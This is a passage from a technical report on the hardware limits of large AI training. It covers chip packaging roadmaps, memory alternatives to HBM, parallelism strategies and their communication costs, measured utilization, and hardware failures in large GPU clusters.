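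Even for dense pretraining, the objection assumes that each accelerator works on large matrices. Dividing a model among more accelerators gives each one a smaller piece of a matrix, which lowers the arithmetic intensity of its work.

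## How far can packaging several chips and their memory together go?

Putting more silicon and memory in one package lets developers divide a model into fewer pieces. NVIDIA's Rubin package combines two processor dies with eight HBM stacks. TSMC plans to produce packages with about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks in 2028. These would far exceed the reticle limit, but they would have only half as many HBM stacks per processor die as Rubin, so they would not ease the bandwidth problem unless each stack becomes much faster.

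### How a package joins several dies

The factory prints and tests each die separately, then mounts the good ones side by side on an interposer. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for Chip on Wafer on Substrate. The substrate is a small circuit board that sits under the interposer and connects the package to the rest of the server.

The interposer has to be larger than one exposure, and TSMC can make it in two ways. The older one prints the interposer as a single piece of silicon, stitching neighbouring exposures together. This is much easier than stitching a processor die, because the interposer's wires are far wider than a processor's finest features. The newer version, CoWoS-L, puts small silicon bridges under the gaps between neighbouring dies, where the wiring has to be dense, and uses coarser wiring everywhere else. Each bridge fits easily in one exposure, so lithography no longer limits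 the interposer's size. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC Preps 6x Reticle Size Super Carrier Interposer for Extreme SiP Processors*, reported that CoWoS-L has wiring layers on both faces of the interposer, partly to improve yield.

Two dies on an interposer can exchange data about as fast as they can read HBM. NVIDIA gives 10 TB/s for the link between the two dies of a Blackwell GPU, whose HBM provides 8 TB/s. If a program spreads its data evenly over all eight stacks, each die reads half its data from memory attached to the other die. At full memory speed each die reads 4 TB/s, so 2 TB/s crosses the link in each direction. Even if the 10 TB/s counts both directions together, this traffic uses less than half of the link's capacity. Rubin's memory is 2.4 times as fast, so the same pattern would put 9.6 TB/s on the link, which on the same count would nearly fill a link as fast as Blackwell's.

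Software can treat two dies as one GPU when they share a single address space, the hardware keeps their caches consistent and the link is fast enough for a program to ignore where its data is stored. In AMD's MI250X, from 2021, the link was too slow for this. It carried only 0.4 TB/s, while the two dies had a combined memory bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s. The operating system presented the dies as two separate GPUs, and programmers had to divide the work between them as if they were in different packages.

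Distant memory takes longer to reach, even over a fast link. On the B200, Fan and colleagues found that reads from the farther HBM take two-thirds longer than reads from the nearer HBM. The extra delay matters little for large matrix multiplications, but programs with many short, dependent steps run faster if they keep data on the side of the package that uses it.

### TSMC's roadmap

TSMC measures its packages in multiples of the 858 square mm reticle limit:

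| Production | Size (reticle limits) | Area (mm²) | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 | 4,719 | 12 |
| 2027 (planned) | 9.5 | 8,151 | 12 |
| 2028 (planned) | 14 | 12,012 | 20 |
| 2029 (planned) | more than 14 | more than 12,012 | 24 |

Most of this comes from TSMC itself. In its April 2026 announcement, the company confirmed that it was producing the 5.5-reticle package and said it planned a 14-reticle package with 20 memory stacks for 2028 and a larger one for 2029. A TSMC executive later said the 2029 package would have 24 stacks, according to Focus Taiwan. The 9.5-reticle package planned for 2027 is less certain. Converge Digest reported it from TSMC's 2025 symposium, but the 2026 announcement lists no size between 5.5 and 14 reticles. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* still includes it with HBM5 memory, which looks too early for 2027, when NVIDIA plans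 to use HBM4E.

TSMC has narrowly missed a target of this kind before. In 2023, when its largest interposers measured 3.3 reticles, it said it would qualify a six-reticle version in 2025. In 2026 it was producing 5.5-reticle interposers.

From 2026 to 2028, the package area increases 2.5-fold, but the number of HBM stacks increases only 1.7-fold. Rubin has four stacks per processor die, while a package with ten dies and 20 stacks has two. Each stack would have to be twice as fast just to keep the same bandwidth per die, and each die will also do more arithmetic by then.

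TSMC expects faster stacks to make up most of the difference. It compares a 2029 package with a 2024 design that has two processor dies and eight HBM3 stacks, and projects 48 times as many compute transistors and 34 times the memory bandwidth. The transistor figure is equivalent to 12 times as many dies with four times the density. It somewhat overstates the gain over the leading accelerators of 2024, because the reference dies use a 7 nm process and those accelerators already used denser ones.

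TSMC's projected 34-fold increase in bandwidth over the 2024 design is much more ambitious. Going from eight stacks to 24 only triples bandwidth, so each stack would have to be about 11 times as fast as HBM3, or 9.3 TB/s. Standard HBM4 reaches 2 TB/s. If stacks keep improving at the rate they have since 2013, they will be about 4.4 times as fast as HBM3 by 2029, and the package will have roughly 13 times the bandwidth of the 2024 design. Even if TSMC's projection comes true, the number of transistors will grow 1.4 times as much as bandwidth.

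Beyond CoWoS, TSMC plans a package called SoW-X, which would join separately made dies and memory across an area of 40 reticles, about half a wafer. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC unveils A13 process at North American forum* gives 2029 as the target date for SoW-X.

### Warping, heat and yield

As a package cools after soldering, silicon typically shrinks by about 3 parts per million per degree and the organic substrate under it by about 15. Over a width of 100 mm and a drop of 200 degrees, the silicon would shrink by 0.06 mm and the substrate by 0.3 mm if they were separate. Because they are joined, the package bends. The solder bumps under a die are only a few hundredths of a millimetre tall, so a slight bend can lift some of them off their contacts.

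The size and arrangement of the dies affect how the substrate bends. With four processor dies in a two-by-two square, the substrate bent in several directions and the dies did not make full contact, according to an industry newsletter cited in 龙's *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议*. A die without full contact cannot send all of its signals, so the package does not work.

Large interposers also waste space on a round wafer. A square 14-reticle interposer is about 110 mm on each side, and only three fit on a 300 mm wafer, covering half of it. TSMC is developing CoPoS, a process that builds packages on rectangular panels. 龙 gives an early panel size of 310 by 310 mm, which would hold four such interposers, and a later size of 515 by 510 mm, which would hold 16. TSMC planned a pilot line for 2026 at the earliest and mass production between late 2028 and mid-2029, too late for packages due in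 2027.

Adding silicon and memory increases the heat a package gives off. By 2023, TSMC had cooled test packages that gave off as much as 2.6 kilowatts, Shilov reported. The 2029 package would have 34 times the bandwidth of eight HBM3 stacks, or 223 TB/s. At roughly 3 picojoules per bit, as in HBM4, its memory alone would use 5.3 kilowatts, about twice as much as those test packages. Future memory will probably use less energy per bit, but the processor dies will add more kilowatts. Tom's Hardware expects such a package to need immersion in liquid, unusually elaborate cold plates or both.

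The same power has to enter the package as electric current. Processor dies run at less than one volt, so 2.6 kilowatts means more than 2,600 amperes. The heat lost in the wiring rises with the square of the current, so larger packages need voltage conversion close to the dies, which takes up space that other components also need.

Packaging yields are high, at least at present sizes. Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said the yield of 5.5-reticle packages was above 98% for several customers' products and as high as 99% for some (TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026)). Focus Taiwan cites a reported yield of about 90% for Intel's EMIB-T, a competing method that embeds the bridges in the substrate.

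Suppose that each die or memory stack has a 0.2% chance of spoiling the package. The yield is then 98% for a package with two dies and eight stacks, 96% for one with four dies and 16 stacks, and 94% for one with ten dies and 20 stacks. Each failure also wastes more good parts in a larger package, but a manufacturer of expensive accelerators could afford such losses. Warping is more serious because it comes from the design rather than from a random fault in one component, so if a design bends too much, most of the packages may fail.

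Tom's Hardware expects the largest packages of the early 2030s to cost about ten times as much as high-end packages of the mid-2020s. If they contain 48 times as many transistors, each transistor will still be cheaper.

### The four-die Rubin Ultra

NVIDIA's plans for Rubin Ultra, the successor to Rubin, show how these difficulties can affect a product. In March 2025, the company announced a GPU for the second half of 2027 that was essentially two Rubins in one package, with four processor dies close to the reticle limit and 16 stacks of HBM4E holding 1 TB in total.

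The four-die Rubin Ultra package would have been larger than anything TSMC was making. Four dies of 800 square mm and 16 memory stacks of up to 141 square mm add up to about 5,460 square mm, or 6.4 reticles, without any gaps between them. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) gives 7.5 to 8 reticles for the complete package, citing the Taiwanese newspaper *Commercial Times*. Rubin Ultra therefore depended on TSMC having its 9.5-reticle packaging ready on time, which was uncertain.

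According to that report, published on 1 April 2026, the foundry was already planning for two dies because four would reduce yield and raise costs. On 30 June, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote on X that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die design over "manufacturing execution concerns". The replacement has two dies, eight HBM4E stacks and about half the performance of the four-die design (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). 龙 reported that some readers complained this was three-month-old news and accused SemiAnalysis of bias against NVIDIA.

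NVIDIA has not confirmed the change. Its only direct reply in July was "Our roadmap is intact", sent to Tom's Hardware for *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). NVIDIA did not say whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. In November, interim chief executive Colette Kress called the roadmap "on track" in NVIDIA's quarterly results. NVIDIA did not mention the number of dies in either statement.

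The reports are nevertheless credible because they agree on the outcome and give a physical reason for it, which the size of the package supports. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, later reported a separate cut to the height of the memory stacks.

If NVIDIA has dropped the four-die package, the balance between arithmetic and memory hardly changes, because the two-die and four-die designs both have four memory stacks per die. But the dies would be less closely connected. Wccftech cites analysts who expect NVIDIA to join two-die packages on a circuit board instead, so data that would have crossed an interposer would have to travel between packages. Rubin's NVLink carries 3 TB/s per GPU, less than a third as much as the link inside a Blackwell package.

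Developers would also lose a GPU with 1 TB of memory, close to the 1.3 TB that Tithi and colleagues recommend. Customers could still buy the same number of dies in twice as many packages, but each package would hold half as much of the model.

### Alternatives to HBM beside the die

Several other designs bring memory closer to the arithmetic units or fit more into the package. The table compares them with Rubin, using manufacturers' figures for the two SRAM-based chips. The entry for stacked SRAM assumes a full-size die that holds only SRAM.

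| Design | Capacity | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin package, HBM4 | 288 GB | 19.2 | training and serving |
| Cerebras WSE-3, a wafer-scale chip | 44 GB | 21,000 | training and serving |
| Groq's first chip, SRAM only | 0.23 GB | 80 | serving |
| SRAM die stacked with a processor die | up to 4 GB | depends on design | training and serving |
| One stack of high-bandwidth flash | 512–1,024 GB | 1.6–2 | serving |

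**Wafer-scale chips.** Cerebras, an American chip company, leaves almost the whole wafer in one piece. Its WSE-3, from 2024, measures 46,225 square mm, the area of 54 full exposure fields, and has 900,000 small cores with SRAM beside each one. Its memory bandwidth is about 1,100 times Rubin's, but its 44 GB capacity is less than a sixth of Rubin's. At 16 bytes per parameter, that limits training to models with fewer than three billion parameters.

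Cerebras trains larger models by weight streaming. The weights and optimizer state stay in an external memory system, which sends the weights to the wafer one layer at a time. The wafer applies each layer to the whole batch, keeps the activations and discards the weights. During the backward pass, the weights arrive again, last layer first, and the wafer sends the gradients to the external system, which updates the weights. If several wafers work together, each receives the same weights and a different share of the batch, so developers don't have to split the model. The network adds up the wafers' gradients on the way back to the external system.

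The wafer's external connection limits this method, because it carries only about 150 GB/s. Loading GPT-3's 16-bit weights would take 2.3 seconds for each pass. Even if the wafer kept only the input of every layer and recomputed the rest, its 44 GB would hold the activations of just nine GPT-3 sequences. The forward arithmetic for those sequences would take about half a second at a tenth of Cerebras's advertised peak speed. By this estimate, the wafer would be idle most of the time while weights loaded, unless it also moved activations elsewhere. The method works better for narrower models, because more of their tokens fit on the wafer. It works badly for mixture-of-experts models, because all the experts' weights have to cross the link even though each token uses only a few of them.

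Serving avoids the slow link because the weights don't change and can stay in SRAM. Llama 3 70B's 140 GB of weights fit on four wafers, which can read them far faster than any HBM system can.

**SRAM-heavy chips.** Groq's chips apply the same idea at ordinary die size. The first has 230 MB of SRAM and no HBM, so holding the 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 610 chips. Training that model at 16 bytes per parameter would take almost 4,900 chips, with no space left for activations. When serving a model, many of these chips working together can produce each token very quickly. NVIDIA has adopted the approach for serving, and in March 2026 it introduced a rack of Groq chips called LPX (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026, *Nvidia*).

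Dies can also be stacked, with connections spread over their whole area instead of along an edge. By 2029, TSMC plans to stack two processor dies made with its A14 process, with connections 1.8 times as dense as in its 2 nm version. Using both dies for arithmetic is difficult because the lower die can overheat under the upper one, and the upper die has to draw its power through the lower. Many designs therefore use the lower die for cache, and Tom's Hardware notes that AMD's processors do this.

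A full-size die of SRAM would hold roughly 35 times as much as an H100's on-die memory. Because data reuse grows with the square root of SRAM capacity, the extra SRAM could cut HBM traffic for large matrix products about sixfold in both training and serving. It would help much less with small experts, whose weights the GPU reuses very little, and it would add very little memory capacity.

Stacking DRAM on the processor would provide more capacity and help training, because DRAM is easy to rewrite. But either the processor's heat would pass through the memory, or the memory would block the processor's power supply. Heat is a problem because DRAM usually needs refreshing twice as often above 85°C. A related approach, processing-in-memory, puts simple arithmetic units in the memory. Patel and Singh consider it the most promising near-term answer to the memory wall, working alongside GPUs. Processing-in-memory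 is best for operations with low arithmetic intensity, which are much more common in generating text than in pretraining.

**High-bandwidth flash** is a stack of flash memory dies, the kind used in solid-state drives, in the shape of an HBM stack. *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026) describes stacks with 14 to 40 times the capacity of current HBM and similar read bandwidth. A read takes one or two microseconds to begin, but a model uses its weights in a largely predictable order, so the controller can fetch them in advance.

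Flash is far slower to write than to read. It cannot overwrite a page until it has erased the whole block containing that page, which takes about 3 milliseconds, and each page then takes 50 microseconds to write. A stack of 16 dies, each with 32 independent sections, reads up to 2 TB/s but writes only about 40 GB/s, so rewriting all 512 GB takes around 14 seconds. Training changes every weight at every step, and flash cells of this type typically survive about 100,000 erasures. A stack that was rewritten continuously would reach that number in 16 days.

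Even reading causes some wear, because each read slightly disturbs neighbouring cells. The controller has to copy a block to a fresh place after 100,000 to a million reads. A dense model generating 20 tokens a second would reach 100,000 reads in about five seconds, because a block has 1,024 pages and every token requires reading all of them. Oliveira and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, propose a spare section in each die that takes the copies while the other sections continue to serve reads. In their evaluation, the complete design needed about a third as many GPU packages as an HBM-only system to generate a token every 50 milliseconds. The benefit is mainly for small installations, because large data centres already use many GPUs for speed, and together those GPUs have enough HBM for the weights.

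Reinforcement learning may be an exception to flash being useful only for serving. The weights stay fixed while the model generates its attempts, which takes minutes in long runs. After each update, a system could write the new weights to flash in 14 seconds or less and use the freed HBM for the key-value caches, which limit how many sequences fit. The optimizer state and gradients would still need to stay in DRAM.

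## What does it cost to spread training over many chips?

Even a package with 1 TB of memory could hold only a small part of the largest models during training. Developers therefore divide training among many accelerators, usually thousands, which must exchange data at every step. Published results since 2024 mostly show accelerators working at 20 to 55% of their peak arithmetic speed. Communication causes part of the loss, and how much it causes depends mainly on whether the heaviest traffic stays on the fastest links.

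### Ways to divide the work

In **data parallelism**, every accelerator stores the whole model and processes a different part of the batch. The accelerators combine their gradients through an all-reduce, in which each one first collects one slice of the gradients from all the others and adds it up, then sends the summed slice to all the others. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that each accelerator has to receive about two numbers per parameter, regardless of how many take part. Much of this traffic can overlap with arithmetic, because the gradients of the last layers are ready while the accelerator is still computing those of earlier layers.

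**Sharding.** Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every accelerator stores the same 16 bytes per parameter. Rajbhandari and colleagues' ZeRO method removes these duplicates in three stages. Stage 1 divides the optimizer state among the accelerators, stage 2 also divides the gradients, and stage 3 also divides the weights. With 64 accelerators, each one stores 4.2 bytes per parameter in stage 1, 2.2 in stage 2 and 0.25 in stage 3.

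Stages 1 and 2 need no extra traffic if the accelerators exchange gradients once per step. Between the two halves of the all-reduce, each accelerator updates its own slice of the weights, then sends out the new weights instead of the summed gradients. In stage 3, also called fully sharded data parallelism, accelerators collect each layer's weights just before using them, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass. This raises the traffic from two numbers per parameter to three.

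In **tensor parallelism**, each accelerator in a group stores a slice of every weight matrix, and all of them work on the same tokens. In the feed-forward block, for example, an accelerator takes some columns of the first matrix and the matching rows of the second. Its result is a partial sum, so the group must add the partial sums with an all-reduce before the next block can start. A standard transformer layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. They are hard to overlap with computation because the next calculation depends on their results.

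**Pipeline parallelism.** Each accelerator stores a few layers and passes its activations on to the next one. This requires little traffic but leaves accelerators idle at the start and end of each step. To limit the idle time, developers cut the batch into microbatches that follow each other through the pipeline. With *P* stages and *m* microbatches,

idle fraction = (*P* − 1) ÷ (*P* − 1 + *m*)

In a pipeline with *P* stages and *m* microbatches, the last stage is idle for the first *P* − 1 turns and then works for *m* turns. With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, the accelerators are idle 48% of the time.

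Interleaving gives each accelerator several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block. With *i* groups, *m* in the formula becomes *i* × *m*, so eight groups would cut the idle time from 48% to 10%, but traffic would rise about eightfold. Another schedule fills the gaps by calculating weight gradients, which no other stage is waiting for. It can eliminate the idle time but takes about twice as much memory as interleaving.

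**Expert parallelism** stores different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different accelerators. Each accelerator sends its tokens' activations to the accelerators that hold the chosen experts, which send back their results. The traffic depends on the number of tokens and the number of experts chosen for each, but hardly on the total number of experts in the model.

Developers can also split long sequences among accelerators, which is called context parallelism. Attention then needs data about tokens on other accelerators, so the accelerators have to exchange this data in every layer.

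Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the total traffic per training step for the four main methods:

| Method | Stored on each accelerator | Numbers exchanged per step, all accelerators together |
|---|---|---|
| Data | the whole model | 2*W*(*N* − 1) |
| Tensor | a slice of every matrix | about 8*BL*√(*hfN*) for large *N* |
| Pipeline | some of the layers | 2*Bh*(*iP* − 1) |
| Expert | some of the experts | 2*Bh*(*L* − 1)(*N* − 1)/*N* |

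*W* is the number of parameters, *B* the number of tokens in the batch, *L* the number of layers, *h* the hidden dimension and *f* the width of the feed-forward block. *N* is the number of parts the method divides the work into.

The table describes a simplified model that has no separate attention blocks and sends each token to a single expert. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts and has to bring all eight results back, so its expert traffic is about 16 times what the formula gives.

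Only the traffic for data parallelism is independent of the batch size, so a larger batch reduces that traffic relative to arithmetic but does not do the same for the other three kinds. If network bandwidth were the only concern, the best way to use 16 times as many accelerators for a dense model would be to double the data and pipeline splits and quadruple the tensor split. Memory, idle time and the layout of the network matter too, so finding a good combination is difficult. When Tithi and colleagues simulated a cluster of about 65,500 GPUs, performance differed by up to 80% even among the best 5,000 configurations.

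### A worked example

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta divided the training of Llama 3 405B among up to 16,384 H100s, housed in servers of eight. Meta split each layer among the eight GPUs of a server, the 126 layers among 16 servers, and the batch among 128 groups of 16 servers. Each step processed 16.8 million tokens.

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. One step therefore takes 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. At the H100's 16-bit peak, that would take 2.5 seconds. The measured speed was 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, so a step took about 6.2 seconds.

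The traffic per GPU follows from the same figures:

- **Tensor.** Each group processes 131,072 tokens per step, and each token has 16,384 activations of two bytes, or 4.3 GB in total. In an all-reduce among eight GPUs, each one receives 1.75 times that amount. With four all-reduces in each of eight layers, this comes to 240 GB.
- **Pipeline.** If the GPUs use the most interleaving possible, with eight groups of one layer, each one sends an eighth of the activations eight times in each direction. This comes to 8.6 GB.
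- **Data.** Each GPU holds 3.2 billion parameters. It exchanges gradients in 32 bits and weights in 16 bits, or 19 GB altogether.

The next table shows how long these transfers would take at full link speed. The H100 columns use 450 GB/s for links inside a server, as given by Tithi and colleagues, and 50 GB/s for Meta's network. The GB200 columns keep the same division of work but use 900 GB/s inside a rack and 100 GB/s between racks.

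| | Data per GPU | H100, inside server | H100, network | GB200, inside rack | GB200, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 240 GB | 0.53 s | 4.8 s | 0.27 s | 2.4 s |
| Pipeline | 8.6 GB | 0.02 s | 0.17 s | 0.01 s | 0.09 s |
| Data | 19 GB | 0.04 s | 0.38 s | 0.02 s | 0.19 s |

At peak speed, the arithmetic takes 2.5 seconds on the H100s and 1.0 second on the GB200s. Sending the tensor traffic over the network would take about twice as long as the arithmetic on either system. Meta therefore kept the tensor traffic inside the server and used the network for the pipeline and data traffic.

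The actual step took 3.7 seconds longer than the ideal one, and communication accounts for less than a third of that. The transfers would add about 1.1 seconds even if none of them overlapped with arithmetic, and pipeline idle time would add roughly 0.65 seconds with full interleaving. The remaining two seconds or so probably come partly from transfers running below the rated link speed, and partly from matrix units running below their peak and from steps such as normalization, which wait for data from HBM.

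Splitting the same batch over more GPUs increases the time spent on communication relative to arithmetic. Each GPU does less arithmetic, but if the number of data-parallel groups grows, it still exchanges the same 19 GB of gradients and weights. When Meta went from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384, utilization fell from 43% to 41%, which the company attributed to the smaller batch per group. At around 109,000 GPUs, the gradient exchange would take as long as the arithmetic would at peak speed, and each group would have only two or three sequences to fill 16 pipeline stages. A larger batch would solve both problems, but only up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra tokens per step improve the model very little.

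### Smaller pieces need more memory bandwidth

Dividing a model also increases the demand on each accelerator's own HBM, because smaller matrices have a lower arithmetic intensity. The table shows by how much for a feed-forward matrix in Llama 3 405B, with 16-bit numbers and a microbatch of 8,192 tokens:

| Division of the matrix | Piece on each GPU | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53,248 × 16,384 | 4,953 |
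| 8 ways | 6,656 × 16,384 | 3,000 |
| 64 ways | 832 × 16,384 | 722 |
| 512 ways, along one side | 104 × 16,384 | 102 |
| 512 ways, along both sides | 1,664 × 1,024 | 588 |

With Meta's eight-way split, the arithmetic intensity is still ten times the H100's balance point of 295 FLOP per byte. If the matrix were split into narrow strips across 512 GPUs, the intensity would fall to 102 FLOP per byte, and an H100 could reach only about a third of its peak throughput. Splitting the matrix along both dimensions avoids most of this loss. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that, for a given number of GPUs, both HBM traffic and network traffic are lowest when the three dimensions of each GPU's multiplication are equal.

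Small microbatches have the same effect. A GPU has to read its weights from HBM again for every microbatch, so the smaller microbatches that keep a pipeline full also increase memory traffic. With 512 tokens per microbatch instead of 8,192, the intensity of the eight-way split falls from 3,000 to 462 FLOP per byte. In 8-bit arithmetic it would be 924, barely above Rubin's balance point of 911. Training the same model on the same type of GPU can therefore be limited by arithmetic on a few hundred GPUs but by memory bandwidth on many thousands.

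### Larger scale-up domains

A scale-up domain is the group of accelerators joined by the fastest links. With the GB200, NVIDIA expanded it from eight GPUs in a server to 72 in a rack. The larger domain helps mixture-of-experts models more than dense models, because eight GPUs are often enough for tensor parallelism, while experts may need to be spread over 64 or more.

*LatentMoE* (2026) describes Qwen3-235B with its 128 experts spread over 64 GPUs of a GB200 rack. Each token goes to eight experts, and the hidden dimension is 4,096. In one layer, a GPU with 4,096 tokens sends 264 MB to the experts in 16-bit format and gets the same amount back. The two transfers take about 0.59 milliseconds over the rack's links, compared with 0.49 milliseconds for the experts' arithmetic at peak speed. Over a 50 GB/s network they would take 10.6 milliseconds, more than 20 times as long as the arithmetic.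 Software can reduce the network traffic by sending a token only once to a server that holds several of its experts, but it can't close the gap completely.

NVIDIA found the same contrast in practice with DeepSeek-V3, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*. On H100s, a group of 64 GPUs spans eight servers, and exchanging tokens with standard software would take nearly half of each training step. The engineers ran much of the exchange at the same time as arithmetic. This required extra buffers, which fit in GPU memory only because the engineers had stored activations in 8 bits. On the GB200, all 64 GPUs fit in one rack, so the engineers did not need this overlap. The main limit became how fast the host processor could start operations on the GPU.

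However, the larger domain did not noticeably raise utilization. Training Qwen3-235B in 16 bits on 256 GPUs ran at 320 trillion FLOP/s per H100 and 750 trillion per GB200 GPU. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) cites NVIDIA specifications that imply a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s for each GPU in the GB200, so the H100 reached 32% of its peak and the GB200 30%. The GB200 does arithmetic 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but its links are only twice as fast. The 72-GPU rack probably kept utilization from falling further, because more of the traffic stayed on fast links.

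Using a rack well also requires splitting different parts of a layer in different ways. Attention has large matrices and benefits from tensor parallelism, which would cut small experts into pieces too small to process efficiently. Older software couldn't set the split for attention and the split for experts independently. In one of NVIDIA's examples with 256 GPUs, it could spread the experts over at most eight GPUs, while newer software can spread them over 64 without changing how it divides attention.

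Tithi and colleagues found in simulations that once the exchange of tokens fits inside the domain, enlarging it further brings diminishing returns. Gradients still have to travel between racks. In *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One*, Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues (2024) estimated how long this would take for models of about 100 trillion parameters on 1.67 million GB200s. For one layer of a dense model, the backward pass would take about 266 milliseconds per sequence, long enough to hide the gradient exchange. In a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size, the backward pass would take only 90 milliseconds, but the exchange between racks would take 178. They concluded that the network would limit training.

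That conclusion depends on generous arithmetic speeds, which match the GB200's peak for sparse matrices. At the dense peak, the backward pass would take about 180 milliseconds, just long enough to cover the gradient exchange. Adding up gradients over several sequences before exchanging them would further reduce the time lost to communication. But the underlying problem remains, because using few experts per token reduces the arithmetic while the gradients of all experts still have to cross the network.

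Google's domains are much larger. Google Cloud describes a "superpod" of 9,600 TPU 8t chips with two petabytes of shared memory, enough for the weights, gradients and optimizer state of a model with 125 trillion parameters. Each chip has twice the previous generation's bandwidth inside the pod and up to four times its bandwidth to the network outside. The chip count is not directly comparable with NVIDIA's 72 GPUs, which all connect through the same switches. Google has traditionally linked each TPU to its nearest neighbours, so data for a distant chip passes through others on the way. This layout suits data and tensor parallelism, because an all-reduce can pass data around a ring of neighbours, but it makes sending tokens to experts all over the pod harder.

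### Measured utilization

Utilization figures normally count only the arithmetic that the model requires, so recomputing activations doesn't raise them. The table gives each result as a share of the GPU's 16-bit peak. The figure for ByteDance's MegaScale system comes from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from the American company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token. Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) in November.

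| Model | Hardware | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 175-billion-parameter model on MegaScale | 12,288 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3 405B, dense | 8,192 H100s | 43% |
| Llama 3 405B, dense | 16,384 H100s | 41% |
| Llama 3 405B, 131,072-token sequences | 16,384 H100s | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA benchmark in 8 bits | 1,024 H100s | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA benchmark in 8 bits | 256 GPUs in GB200 racks | 42% |
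| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA benchmark in 8 bits | 256 GPUs in GB300 racks | 49% |
| Beam, pretraining | 6,144 Blackwell Ultra GPUs | 21% |

Beam's figure is for steady operation. Including slow periods after restarts, the average was 18%. In later training on longer sequences, utilization was 13.7% with a context of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Reflection's count leaves out the arithmetic for attention scores, which was only about 2% of the total in pretraining but grows with sequence length, so the 7.7% figure is probably too low.

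NVIDIA's much higher figures than Beam's come from benchmarks on a few hundred GPUs, with routing that the engineers forced to be even. Beam had to train with a real router on 24 times as many GPUs as the GB300 benchmark. NVIDIA also used 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak speed, so the GB200 result of 42% is only 21% of the hardware's 8-bit peak. Different models and software also make comparisons harder, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) warns about its own results on up to 512 GPUs.

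A more direct test is to run the same model on more GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes this for Solar Open, a mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters. When its developers went from 16 B200 servers to 60, with the model sharded over the whole cluster, throughput fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, presumably per GPU. To recover the speed, they switched to hybrid sharding, in which each group of GPUs holds a complete copy of the model, split among its members. This takes more memory per GPU but keeps most of the traffic within each group.

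### Hardware failures

In most large runs, all accelerators have to work at the same time. Google's Amin Vahdat said of the company's TPU systems that "if any one chip fails, computation stops" (TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*). Training then restarts from the last saved copy of the model, and all work done after that save is lost.

The Llama 3 405B training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Micron attributed 17% of these, or 72, to HBM, making it the second most common cause after other GPU faults, which caused 148. Meta still kept the cluster training productively more than 90% of the time.

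HBM has since become the leading cause of interruptions at Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that HBM faults caused 155 interruptions, or 22.9% of the total, in a later job with about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, which implies that it ran for about 74 days. On that basis, HBM faults per GPU were about a fifth less frequent than in the Llama 3 run, but their share of interruptions rose because Meta had reduced other GPU faults much more.

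Some faults corrupt results without stopping the job. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while training Gemini. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values.

Failures waste training time as well as hardware. During Beam's 21.9 days of pretraining, the job restarted 103 times. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to complete its first new step and another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. Only 77% of the time went into steps that contributed to the final model, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. Since average utilization was 18%, useful training used about 14% of the GPUs' peak capacity over the whole period. After Reflection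 fixed several problems, the productive share of time rose to 92% in the last 3.4 days. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, so frequent failures do not have to waste much time at this scale.

Larger clusters are harder to keep running because failures become more frequent and restarts take longer. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs and restarts of up to 10 minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. The failure rate is almost three times what we would expect from the 32,000-GPU job, so it may not apply to every cluster of this size.

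Meta's solution divides the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops, while the others continue with a smaller batch. The repaired group copies the current weights and optimizer state from a healthy one and contributes zeros to the gradient exchange until it has caught up. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this method reduced the delay per failure from 10 minutes to 3, and it would raise productive time to 80%. Tests on 256 GPUs found no significant harm to the model, but nobody has compared full-size runs with and without the method.

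This method needs more memory, because every group has to store all the weights and optimizer state. Smaller groups would lose less work when one fails, but each GPU would have to hold a larger share of the model. Meta moves part of the optimizer state to the host processors' memory to make room, and bringing it back takes about 60 milliseconds per gigabyte.

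## How large can a training run become before data movement stops it?

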